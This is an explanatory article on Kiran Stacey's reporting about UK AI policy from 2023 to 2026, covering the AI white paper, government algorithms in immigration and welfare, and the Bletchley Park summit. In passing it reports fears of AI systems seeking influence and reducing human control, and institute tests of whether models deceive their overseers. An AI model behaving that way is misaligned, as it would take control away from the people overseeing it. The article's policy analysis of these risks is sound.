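# Kiran Stacey's reporting on UK AI policy and the AI safety summits

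## Kiran Stacey and the report on Rishi Sunak's change of course, May 2023

Kiran Stacey is a British political journalist who writes for the Guardian and previously worked for the Financial Times. Since 2023, Stacey has reported on how UK governments handle artificial intelligence (AI), from Rishi Sunak's time as prime minister to Andy Burnham's government in 2026. The reports cover the rules ministers want, their arrangements with the companies that build the most capable systems, and the results of the AI safety summits that began in Britain. Political reporting of this sort often relies on unnamed officials to describe plans that ministers have not announced, so readers can judge it properly only once they know what became of those plans.

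Independent pages confirm little about Stacey's career. Spectra, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' online magazine, lists Stacey as the Financial Times's South Asia correspondent but gives no date. Searches found no Financial Times article by Stacey on AI. AI has not been Stacey's only subject, as ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of kiran stacey* lists a November 2025 episode of the Guardian's Politics Weekly in which Stacey discussed the Labour government's asylum plans. The account below relies on what officials, other outlets and commentators wrote, not on Stacey's articles.

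### The policy of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented Parliament with the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). White papers are formal statements of policy that often precede a law, but this one proposed none. "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation," the foreword reads, on the ground that legislating too early would burden businesses.

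Ministers instead set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, using the powers they already had. There would be no new AI regulator, but a team inside government would keep a register of risks and watch for gaps. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, but reserved the right not to if the voluntary arrangement worked.

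The scheme fitted general-purpose systems badly. A medical device regulator can oversee a device that uses AI, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is used in medicine, law, banking and search engines at once. The UK government conceded that such models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but judged it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them. It suggested one possible measure, monitoring the computing power that companies use in training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size.

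Officials later settled on the term "frontier AI" for the most capable of these systems. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the November 2023 summit, defines it as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore stop being frontier AI as the technology advances. The definition also excludes powerful systems with a narrow purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

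In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the Government Office for Science, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, and added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and resist being switched off. The discussion paper also describes a slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions because AI makes them cheaply or well, and then find it hard to take them back.

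Both papers date from October 2023, but ministers had already raised the idea in their March white paper. It listed existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, among the "high impact but low probability" risks for the central team to monitor.

### The report of 26 May 2023

Stacey and Rowena Mason, a Guardian colleague, reported on 26 May 2023 that Sunak wanted tighter rules on AI because the white paper was already out of date. The paper was eight weeks old, and the government's 12-week consultation on it was still open.

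The fullest independent account is *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak considering new rules to regulate AI*, from the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate. It is inconsistent about how committed Sunak and the government were to changing the rules. In the text, Sunak "aims to update" the government's guidelines and the government "could tighten" regulation, but in the headline he is only "considering" new rules. Whether the Guardian's report proved right depends a good deal on which of these the Guardian meant.

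Only one remark in this account clearly comes from an unnamed official, a government spokesperson who said that regulation was there to keep the public safe and that some of the technology was "moving so fast" that nobody knew where it stood. This is a reason to review the policy, but it doesn't commit ministers to anything. CryptoSlate attributes the harsher judgement, that the white paper was out of date, only to the Guardian. It may have come from an official, a critic or the reporters themselves.

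Industry's role is less clear. Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 24 May, and Sundar Pichai of Google on 26 May. CryptoSlate reports none of their views on British rules, though it mentions that Altman had called for AI regulation before the US Senate on 16 May. The day after CryptoSlate's article, Punching Up, an often humorous student journalism site in Sheffield, said outright that the talks had made the white paper obsolete by moving the government from experimentation towards discipline.

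The official account of the first meeting does not support that. In the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Sunak argued that regulation would have to keep pace with fast-moving advances. The statement gives this as the reason for the white paper's "agile response", so the government was defending the paper in public two days before the Guardian's story. The executives agreed to work with officials on the approach and with the new Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding.

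According to the same statement, the prime minister and the executives "discussed" risks that ranged from disinformation and national security to existential threats, the phrase that caught most attention. CryptoSlate reported that the government had acknowledged potential "existential threats", but nobody in the statement asserts that the threats are real or says how likely they are. In March the phrase had appeared in a box about risk monitoring. Its use in a statement from the prime minister is some evidence for the change of mood the Guardian described.

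CryptoSlate also distinguishes Sunak's effort, reportedly to seek an international agreement, from that of MPs from more than one party, who wanted legislation on companies working with AI inside the UK. Either effort could have led to a new regulatory body, but in CryptoSlate's account only the MPs' plan was clearly about domestic law.

### From London Tech Week to "not to rush to regulate"

Observers disagreed almost at once about whether Sunak had changed course. Five days after the Guardian's report, Hayward (2023) wrote in the New Statesman article *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that the government was "keenly light touch". Hayward was responding to a one-sentence statement, signed by more than 350 scientists and industry leaders, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hayward thought the government was still reluctant to give its principles the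 force of law, and worried that Britain would be squeezed between the United States and the European Union, whose AI Act was nearly finished.

Sunak announced the first global summit on AI safety during a trip to the United States in early June, according to The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, saw the whole change of course as opportunism. In an essay republished by Inforrm, a media law blog, Sanchez-Graells argued that no technical breakthrough had created a new need for regulation, that critics already thought the white paper lax and outdated, and that a government trying to build a "British ChatGPT" had an interest in shaping global standards. Part of this is persuasive, but the claim that experts were united in putting the risk of extinction "close to zero" is not, given who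 had just signed the statement on extinction.

In *PM London Tech Week speech*, given on 12 June, Sunak (2023) promised safety research at home, cooperation abroad and more AI in public services. He said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, and that Britain would become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Tighter rules might have been expected, but he did not promise a British law. He did not mention the white paper either, and his audience of technology investors and founders would almost certainly have noticed if he had retracted it.

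Asked that day whether he believed in an existential risk, Sunak did not answer yes or no. Hughes (2023), in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, reports that he first mentioned jobs and misuse by "bad actors", then systems that can do things their makers did not foresee, and then "very significant risks that some would call existential". He called that concerning and a reason for "guardrails". The word does not specify whether he meant laws, tests or promises from companies, and vague words like this one caused much of the confusion about his policy in these months.

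Lawyers who followed the subject still saw a move towards regulation. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), described the June speech as continuing "a policy shift away from an innovation-first approach". This supports Stacey and Mason's account of the direction of policy. But the firm was interpreting the same speeches as everyone else, and the firmest measure it could cite was the companies' voluntary offer of access.

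Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said at the Royal Society on 26 October that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that people need not lose sleep over this, and that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

In October he gave two reasons for waiting. He said that Britain had a presumption in favour of innovation, as a point of principle, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The second reason is odd because in May the spokesperson had used much the same premise, the speed and obscurity of the technology, to justify revisiting the rules.

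Instead of legislation, Sunak offered government testing of models through a new AI Safety Institute. He argued that companies should not mark "their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But the testing depended on access that the companies had granted voluntarily. Quartz carried an Associated Press report headlined *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* (2023) five months after the Guardian had reported an appetite for tighter rules.

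The employers' group CBI (2023) welcomed the confirmation that the UK would not rush, though it also wanted "immediate effective governance" of the AI that firms were already adopting. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise that we do not understand AI, calling it "overly bleak" and pointing to years of research on how AI works and on its social risks. The Institute for Government, a think tank, made a more tactical objection, that a country with light regulation at home could end up with little influence if the US and the EU agreed on prescriptive rules. Mittelstadt's objection seems stronger, since a government can know enough to require safety tests without being able to explain everything a model does.

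### Did the rules tighten?

No law followed under Sunak, and in that plain sense "tighten rules" proved wrong. The claim about the white paper needs more care.

Sunak never disowned the paper. After the October speech he still defended "a principles-based, proportionate approach", and City AM's *Rishi Sunak* quotes him calling the government's approach "absolutely the right one for the country". Ministers took the same line in the UK government's response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024). They kept the five principles and the existing regulators, allocated £10 million to improve those regulators' skills, and judged the overall approach "right today".

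The government had, however, changed its position on general-purpose models. In March 2023 it considered specific action on such models premature. Eleven months later it made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few companies that develop the most capable ones, and accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures. It set no date, and promised a law only once ministers were "confident that it is the right thing to do". The white paper's treatment of frontier AI had therefore gone out of date, roughly as Stacey and Mason had reported, but the rest of the paper still stood.

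The February 2024 response is the best evidence in the report's favour, because it shows ministers seriously weighing binding rules. But it came nine months later, after a summit and a consultation, so it cannot establish what Sunak wanted in May 2023. A claim about "considering" a change also deserves only limited credit, because it could be made at any time about a government that had said from the start that it might adjust its approach. Donelan had written in the original foreword that the approach "may also need to adjust" as the technology evolved.

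Officials may have talked up tighter rules in May to give Sunak something to take to Washington, which would fit Sanchez-Graells's reading and the timing of the trip. The taskforce's funding and the later institute are evidence against the view that it was all for show, but legislation may still never have been close. After winning the 2024 election, Labour promised an AI bill of its own, then delayed it. RPC's *Part 1*, a law firm's guide to UK AI regulation written during that delay, still gives the March 2023 white paper and the February 2024 response as the guidance for companies.

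## The investigation into government use of algorithms, October 2023

In the week before the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, the Guardian published an investigation by Stacey into the British state's use of AI. Two other outlets described it, crediting the newspaper without naming a reporter. Mitchell (2023) wrote in *Revealed*, an article for the Independent, that at least eight Whitehall departments and several police forces were relying on AI in welfare, immigration and criminal justice. Greenberg covered the findings for Digit, a technology news site, in *Investigation Claims UK Government Using Bias AI*.

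Some of the uses were routine, such as passport gates at airports and the NHS's search for patients who should shield during the pandemic. The complaints of bias concerned a Home Office tool for spotting sham marriages, fraud detection at the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition. None of these tools is frontier AI, because each does one narrow job.

According to Mitchell's headline, the government uses AI "to decide" on benefits and driving licences. The article discusses marriage licences and never mentions driving licences. "Decide" is also too strong for the marriage and welfare tools, which select cases for officials to examine, although being selected can itself cause harm.

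### The sham marriage tool

In immigration law, a sham marriage is one without a genuine relationship that at least one partner enters to get round immigration controls. Registrars must refer a proposed marriage to the Home Office if, for example, one partner is a foreign national with limited or no immigration status. According to Judge Zachary Citron's decision in the Upper Tribunal case *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), software then assesses couples in England and Wales against eight criteria, using the details they gave the registrar and any report of the registrar's suspicions. The Home Office has disclosed only three of the criteria: unusual behaviour that the registrar noticed, the number of journeys the couple have made together, and the age gap between them.

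The Home Office trained the model on the outcomes of past cases. According to Legal Action Group, a legal charity, the model is a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees. By early 2023 the model was using six criteria instead of eight, and the Home Office had not explained when or why it changed them.

The tool gives each couple a pass (green) or a fail (red). Couples who pass can marry after the normal notice period. If a couple fails, the Home Office extends the period and investigates, which can include interviews and demands for documents. An official then decides whether the relationship is genuine. The Home Office told the Public Law Project, a legal charity that campaigns on automated decisions, that since "at least the end of 2021" staff had reviewed every red case before opening an investigation. The department's earlier equality assessment had suggested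 that they did not always do so.

That assessment is also the main evidence of bias. The First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023) records that couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed between 20% and 25% of the time, compared with about 15% for couples with a Pakistani partner and 10% for those with an Indian partner. Mitchell names the same four nationalities as those the tool flagged disproportionately.

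The Home Office had argued in the assessment that the pattern was not in itself indirect discrimination. The BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* reported that the Home Office also denied nationality was a factor and said it took abuse of immigration routes "very seriously". Accounts of the assessment conflict on whether triage used nationality data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that it did, though nationality alone never determined the result, whereas both expert witnesses at the tribunal understood the Home Office to have ruled it out as an input.

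### How a tool can single out a nationality it never sees

Even if the denial is true, the tool could still flag some nationalities more often than others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool flags every couple who have never taken a flight together, and uses no other information. Of 1,000 couples with a partner from country A, 200 have never shared a flight, because many met at work in Britain and visit relatives by coach. Of 1,000 couples with a partner from country B, which is across an ocean, only 100 have never shared one. The tool flags the first group twice as often, although it has no information about nationality.

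Investigators might find 40 sham marriages among the 200 flagged couples from country A and 20 among the 100 from country B. One flag in five would then be correct for each country, so the higher flag rate for country A may reflect a real difference. If they instead find 20 sham marriages in each group, only one flag in ten is correct for country A, and 180 genuine couples from there face an investigation, compared with 80 from country B. The flag rates are the same in both cases, so an observer can't use them to tell which case is true.

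In law, a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the body using it can justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The Home Office therefore has to justify a higher flag rate, but the rate alone does not prove that it has broken the law. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence for the Public Law Project, told the tribunal that the gaps could come from bias, from real differences in the rate of sham marriages, or from both. Binns knew of no justification that the Home Office had offered.

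Binns also explained why investigators' findings are an imperfect check. If officials once looked harder at certain nationalities, they would have found more sham marriages among them, and a model trained on their results would repeat the pattern. Registrars' impressions of how couples behave could introduce bias in the same way. The charity's other witness, the York law professor Joseph Tomlinson, compared the failure rates with each nationality's share of the migrant population. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because a failure rate already accounts for how many couples the tool assessed. Tomlinson acknowledged that the population data was not directly relevant to the question.

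Records that openDemocracy obtained show that officials extended about 15,000 cases for investigation and found 1,319 sham marriages among all the referrals. Even if all the sham marriages were among the extended cases, more than nine in ten investigations did not find one. However, the figures cannot show how accurate the algorithm was, because they include years before it came into use.

### Welfare fraud detection

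Greenberg is less precise about the DWP, writing that an algorithm may have led to some families losing their benefits. The DWP replied that the system was still learning and did not use nationality. Greenberg writes that the department had also admitted at a hearing in September that it did not fully understand the algorithm, and that it planned to invest £70 million in such technology over two years. UKAuthority, citing the National Audit Office, gives about the same sum over three years for advanced analytics in general.

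Neither Mitchell nor Greenberg names the tool. The best-documented candidate is the Universal Credit Advances model, which the DWP has used since 2021–22. Universal Credit is a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and new claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in a public register, the model uses live data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. The department trained it on the outcomes of earlier requests.

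High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or refuses the advance. The employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model picked the case, because the department also sends other cases for review as a control. Refusing an advance does not automatically end the Universal Credit claim. So if families lost their benefits altogether, another decision must have been involved, and perhaps another tool. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes a separate DWP risk review team that examines cases flagged as likely fraud.

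The statistics needed to test the complaint came out only later. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared groups over the year to March 2025. The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer a non-UK national's request as a UK national's, but staff rejected referred requests from both groups at nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 0.97. This resembles the version of the invented example in which the flags are equally accurate, and it is evidence against the simplest charge of bias.

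The test does not settle the complaint. Relative to the number of requests they made, non-UK nationals also had more than twice as many referrals that staff later cleared. The resulting delay was usually short, with a median of one day. The test also depends on staff having correctly judged who was committing fraud. The DWP does not treat nationality as a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, though the Act's definition of race includes it.

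The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The DWP conceded that the model was working less well than it expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it. The department still judged that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. Age was the only protected characteristic it could test, because it lacked data on the others.

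### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images and scores how alike they are. When police use it live on the street, the stored images usually come from a list of people they want to find. A score above a set threshold produces an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer people on the list but wrongly matches more passers-by. The difference in error rates between demographic groups can also change with the threshold.

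Mitchell reports that the Met's tool can make more mistakes with black faces than with white ones, and Greenberg limits this to "certain instances". Neither gives an error rate or a threshold, or says whether the mistakes were missed matches or false matches. The distinction matters because a false match can lead police to stop an innocent person. Neither article includes a response from the Met.

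### What was already public

Others had already reported the sham marriage finding. The Public Law Project (2021) published the red and green ratings and the same four nationalities in February 2021, from documents it obtained under freedom of information law. The tribunal's ruling of 1 February 2023 gave the failure rates, and the BBC covered the issue that year. The Public Law Project had also launched its own register of more than 40 automated systems in government.

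The investigation seems to have added breadth. It counted the departments using algorithms and covered the marriage tool alongside those used in welfare and policing, at a time when ministers wanted attention for their AI policy. It also quoted Marion Oswald, a law professor and former member of the government's advisory board on data ethics, who said that people did not understand why officials used these tools and had no chance to challenge them. Greenberg noted that the government had disbanded an independent board that held it to account on AI.

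### Rulings and disclosures since 2023

The Public Law Project had gone to the tribunal to obtain the Home Office's secret criteria. The judges accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination" but refused disclosure because people arranging sham marriages could use the criteria to avoid detection. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the charity's appeal on 28 February 2024. Judge Citron was ruling on whether the first tribunal had made a legal error, not on whether the tool was lawful.

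The Public Law Project had taken the first formal step towards a judicial review of the tool on 16 February 2023, when it wrote to the Home Office alleging indirect discrimination and excessive secrecy. No court claim appears to have followed. In a May 2026 answer, the Home Office minister Alex Norris confirmed that the referral scheme continues (Parallel Parliament, *Sham Marriage*).

The DWP was slow to disclose its fairness analyses. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department promised to publish them in its 2023–24 accounts, the Public Law Project reported. It also admitted that its pilot algorithm "did not work very well at first". The Public Law Project complained that the accounts, published in July 2024, contained no meaningful information. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal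 analysis from February 2024 had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The charity obtained that analysis only through a freedom of information request. The department did not publish the fuller assessment until July 2025.

The DWP later told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, could not establish whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told a sister publication of Trendall's outlet that the figure raised questions about proportionality. A DWP spokesperson replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call".

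In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model without further action. The IMA explained in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied, based on confidential material, that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor. This is more reassuring about direct discrimination than about indirect discrimination, which can occur without such an input. However, the IMA also considered the fairness assessment and was satisfied with the safeguards.

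The government's public register of algorithms began in 2021 as a voluntary scheme. It has been compulsory for central departments since February 2024, according to Big Brother Watch's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*. Trendall found that it had 125 entries by April 2026, only nine of them from before 2025. The entry for the Advances model was added in December 2025 with 17 fields withheld. Selman pointed out that people cannot appeal against such omissions, although they could under freedom of information law.

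In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an MP asked the DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The department replied in October that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That answer can be true while a model sends requests for advances to staff for review. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model that chooses existing claims for checks, with staff again making the decisions.

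### Present harms and future risks

Greenberg thought biased tools could damage Britain's credibility as a champion of responsible AI just as it hosted the summit. In June, the Public Law Project (2023) had complained more specifically that the AI white paper placed no new obligation on public bodies to be transparent about the AI they used. On this view, ministers were discussing a possible loss of human control while couples and benefit claimants already had trouble finding out how software had treated them. The near-empty register and the unpublished fairness analyses support the charge that ministers were neglecting this problem.

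The opposing view is that the two problems call for different policies, so work on one need not displace work on the other. Testing whether a new chatbot would help with biological weapons reveals nothing about a Home Office model that sorts marriage referrals, and a register of government algorithms does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. For the tools already in use, the Public Law Project pointed to Canada, where federal bodies must assess the likely effects of automated decisions and publish the results.

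Some politicians make both arguments. In a foreword to Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026), the MP Victoria Collins cites warnings from the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a reason for governments to act, then turns to fraud and other harms that people already suffer.

The case for separate policies is sound, but it is a poor defence of what ministers were doing in 2023. According to the Public Law Project, their data protection bill, then before Parliament, would have removed the requirement for public authorities to carry out full impact assessments when they process personal data.

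## The Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute

The AI safety summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. That day the Guardian published two reports by Stacey and a colleague, Dan Milmo. One covered the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risk agreed by the attending governments. The other collected participants' remarks under a headline that began "It's not clear we can control it".

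The words appear to be Elon Musk's. According to Radanliev and Santos (2023), in *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment*, Musk warned that AI was going to be "far smarter than the smartest human" and that it was not clear whether people could control it. The officials and experts who discussed the subject at the summit were more guarded. According to the UK government's summary of the first day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group on loss of control thought current models were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk. The group was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that largely escaped human oversight but, like the government's October paper on future risks, did not rule out an existential threat from later models. Even so, it thought a pause in some frontier development might be suitable.

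### "Catastrophic" danger

Stacey and Milmo's report on the declaration was headlined "UK, US, EU and China sign declaration of AI's 'catastrophic' danger". Security Boulevard's *AI Safety* (2023), a round-up on a computer security site, quoted its main claim, that 28 governments had agreed that AI posed "a potentially catastrophic risk". Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) made the same claim under a similar headline and added that the risk was "to humanity", as did Radanliev and Santos. The official list has 28 countries and the European Union.

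*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They did not mention extinction or estimate how likely a catastrophe was. PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* nevertheless described the summit's agreements as being about "preventing existential risks".

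"Potential for" commits the signatories to little. Someone can say that a chemical works has the potential for catastrophic harm, and should be inspected for that reason, without predicting an explosion. The Guardian's headline dropped the word "potential" and applied to AI in general a sentence that governments had written about frontier models. The headline was not false, because "danger" can also mean a potential for harm, but someone who read only the headline could easily have concluded that governments thought a catastrophe likely. The sentence that Security Boulevard quoted from the report included the qualification.

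The UK government gave the "catastrophic" sentence the same emphasis by quoting it in a press release. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft of 16 October that traced catastrophic harm to the models' "most dangerous capabilities". The final text changed this to "most significant capabilities". The draft also warned of AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final version mentions only "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means roughly that a system might not do what people want. Governments probably meant the word "catastrophic", since they kept it while softening the passages around it.

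The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration may not all have had the same catastrophe in mind. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told a UK Parliament committee that the declaration's catastrophic risks included the possibility that AI could help a terrorist. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, took the consensus to be about future developments and what could happen if nobody made safety a priority.

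Critics disagreed about whether the declaration's wording overstated or understated the risks of AI. Technology experts quoted in City AM's *AI* called the declaration "doom mongering". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *On the UK Summit* that it neglected existential risk, and concluded that the word "catastrophic" would "have to do".

### The hoped-for testing hub

The report's second claim was that the declaration lacked an agreement to strengthen the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce. Some British officials had hoped other countries would agree to this so that the taskforce could test new models from around the world before their release. Radanliev and Santos relay this without naming a source. The Guardian's report is the likely origin, because their account has the same "potentially catastrophic" wording, and the same remarks by the Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui,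 as the passages that Security Boulevard took from Stacey and Milmo.

In the declaration, governments resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to build their own policies, but they did not create such a hub. On the same day, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a separate American institute, which, according to Silicon UK, would develop its own rules for safety, security and testing.

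Whether this was a setback for Britain depends on what ministers had wanted. Greenberg's *Collaboration is Key to UK Gov's AI Safety Summit* reported in October that a draft agenda seen by the Guardian raised the possibility of an AI safety institute as part of the summit's international work. Clifford, the prime minister's representative, played down the idea of a single international tester before the summit began, responding on X that "most countries will want to develop their own capabilities", particularly for evaluating frontier models.

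*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (Bloomberg, 2023) cites a British official who said that Washington had told London of its plans months earlier, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. If so, ministers were not surprised, and any officials still hoping for a single hub either had not been told or were very optimistic. But the official had an obvious reason to deny a snub. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the US had "definitely cut across the summit". Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, did not see how anyone had lost, because the two institutes were going to collaborate. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, went further and presented both institutes as the result of a decision he had taken "along with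 Vice President Kamala Harris".

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day, better explains why a British hub was unlikely. In it, governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading developers are American, so this gave the US government the largest share of the work. Other governments kept the right to protect their citizens from models released in their countries, and could expect to see test results where sharing them was safe and appropriate.

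The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* still called the new body a "global hub", with the US and Singapore among its partners. Later, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Stacey and Milmo were right about the outcome, and the hope they attributed to some officials is plausible. But neither the declaration nor the testing statement shows that Britain formally proposed a single hub to other countries.

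### Diplomatic success or platitudes?

Much of the praise for the summit was about who came. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, calls the declaration a landmark because all the leading AI nations signed it. It adds that Conservative hawks had opposed China's involvement, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Donelan emphasised China's participation in the Commons, recalling incorrect predictions that it would not attend, sign or agree to keep collaborating (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

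The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the declaration as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". It pointed out that high-level agreement was nothing new, since all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized the lack of clear steps towards regulation. Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology minister, responded to the declaration by calling for binding requirements on the companies.

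The critics are right about the lack of commitments. Governments resolved to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", and they merely encouraged companies to be open about their plans. Participants raised bolder ideas, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists as matters for later summits. These included giving the companies' voluntary promises legal force, presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and letting governments test models while companies were still training them.

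But rivals meeting for the first time were never likely to agree to any of this. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) had argued before the summit that it was unlikely to create a definitive international regime and was meant to start a process. By that standard it did well. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, and the attending countries backed a report on the state of the science, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that two weeks earlier these results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He was less impressed by Sunak's public conversation with Musk, which he found "oddly deferential".

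Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, conceded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the agreements were "relatively thin on detail". He argued that the alternative was no summit at all, rather than a better one. This is a good answer to complaints about weak wording, but a poorer one to the open letter in Marcus's *The UK AI Summit*, in which unions and campaign groups called the event a missed opportunity dominated by big technology companies. The hosts could have changed the guest list without losing the summit.

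The declaration's broad support did not extend to the testing statement, which only ten countries, the EU and ten companies joined. China had agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it was not part of this statement, the summit's most practical plan for detecting such harm. Meyer reported that the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions of "like-minded countries".

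### Access to the models

That plan relied on pre-deployment access, which lets outside testers examine a model before its public release. Sunak had announced "early or priority access" in June, but TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the government and the three companies had negotiated the phrase without settling what it meant in practice.

British officials first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Testers with access to the weights can examine a model much more deeply than they can by typing questions into it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might demand the same. Officials soon realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request. They privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

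Testing through the companies' own computers also risked letting employees watch the tests, and a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models and asked about harmless substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

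The taskforce was still working to secure model access when the summit opened. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in a progress update that Mowshowitz quotes that his team had been working with the companies since June "to secure this model access".

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out a broad programme, including tests of whether models could help build weapons or deceive the people overseeing them. But the institute had few powers. It was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The paper acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access, but promised only to "seek" the access that companies had already pledged to the taskforce.

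Ministers made the arrangement sound firmer. Sunak called the testing plan a "landmark agreement", and Donelan told MPs that the summit had secured government-led testing before deployment. In the testing statement, the companies and governments recognised the importance of working together on tests, but the companies did not promise to hand over any particular model. The UK used stronger wording in the chair's summary, which it issued in its own name, writing that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models".

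By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, according to TIME, including at least three before their public launch. These were Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from companies that had made the original promise. No government had obtained this kind of access before 2023, but the institute may have seen most of the 16 models only after their release.

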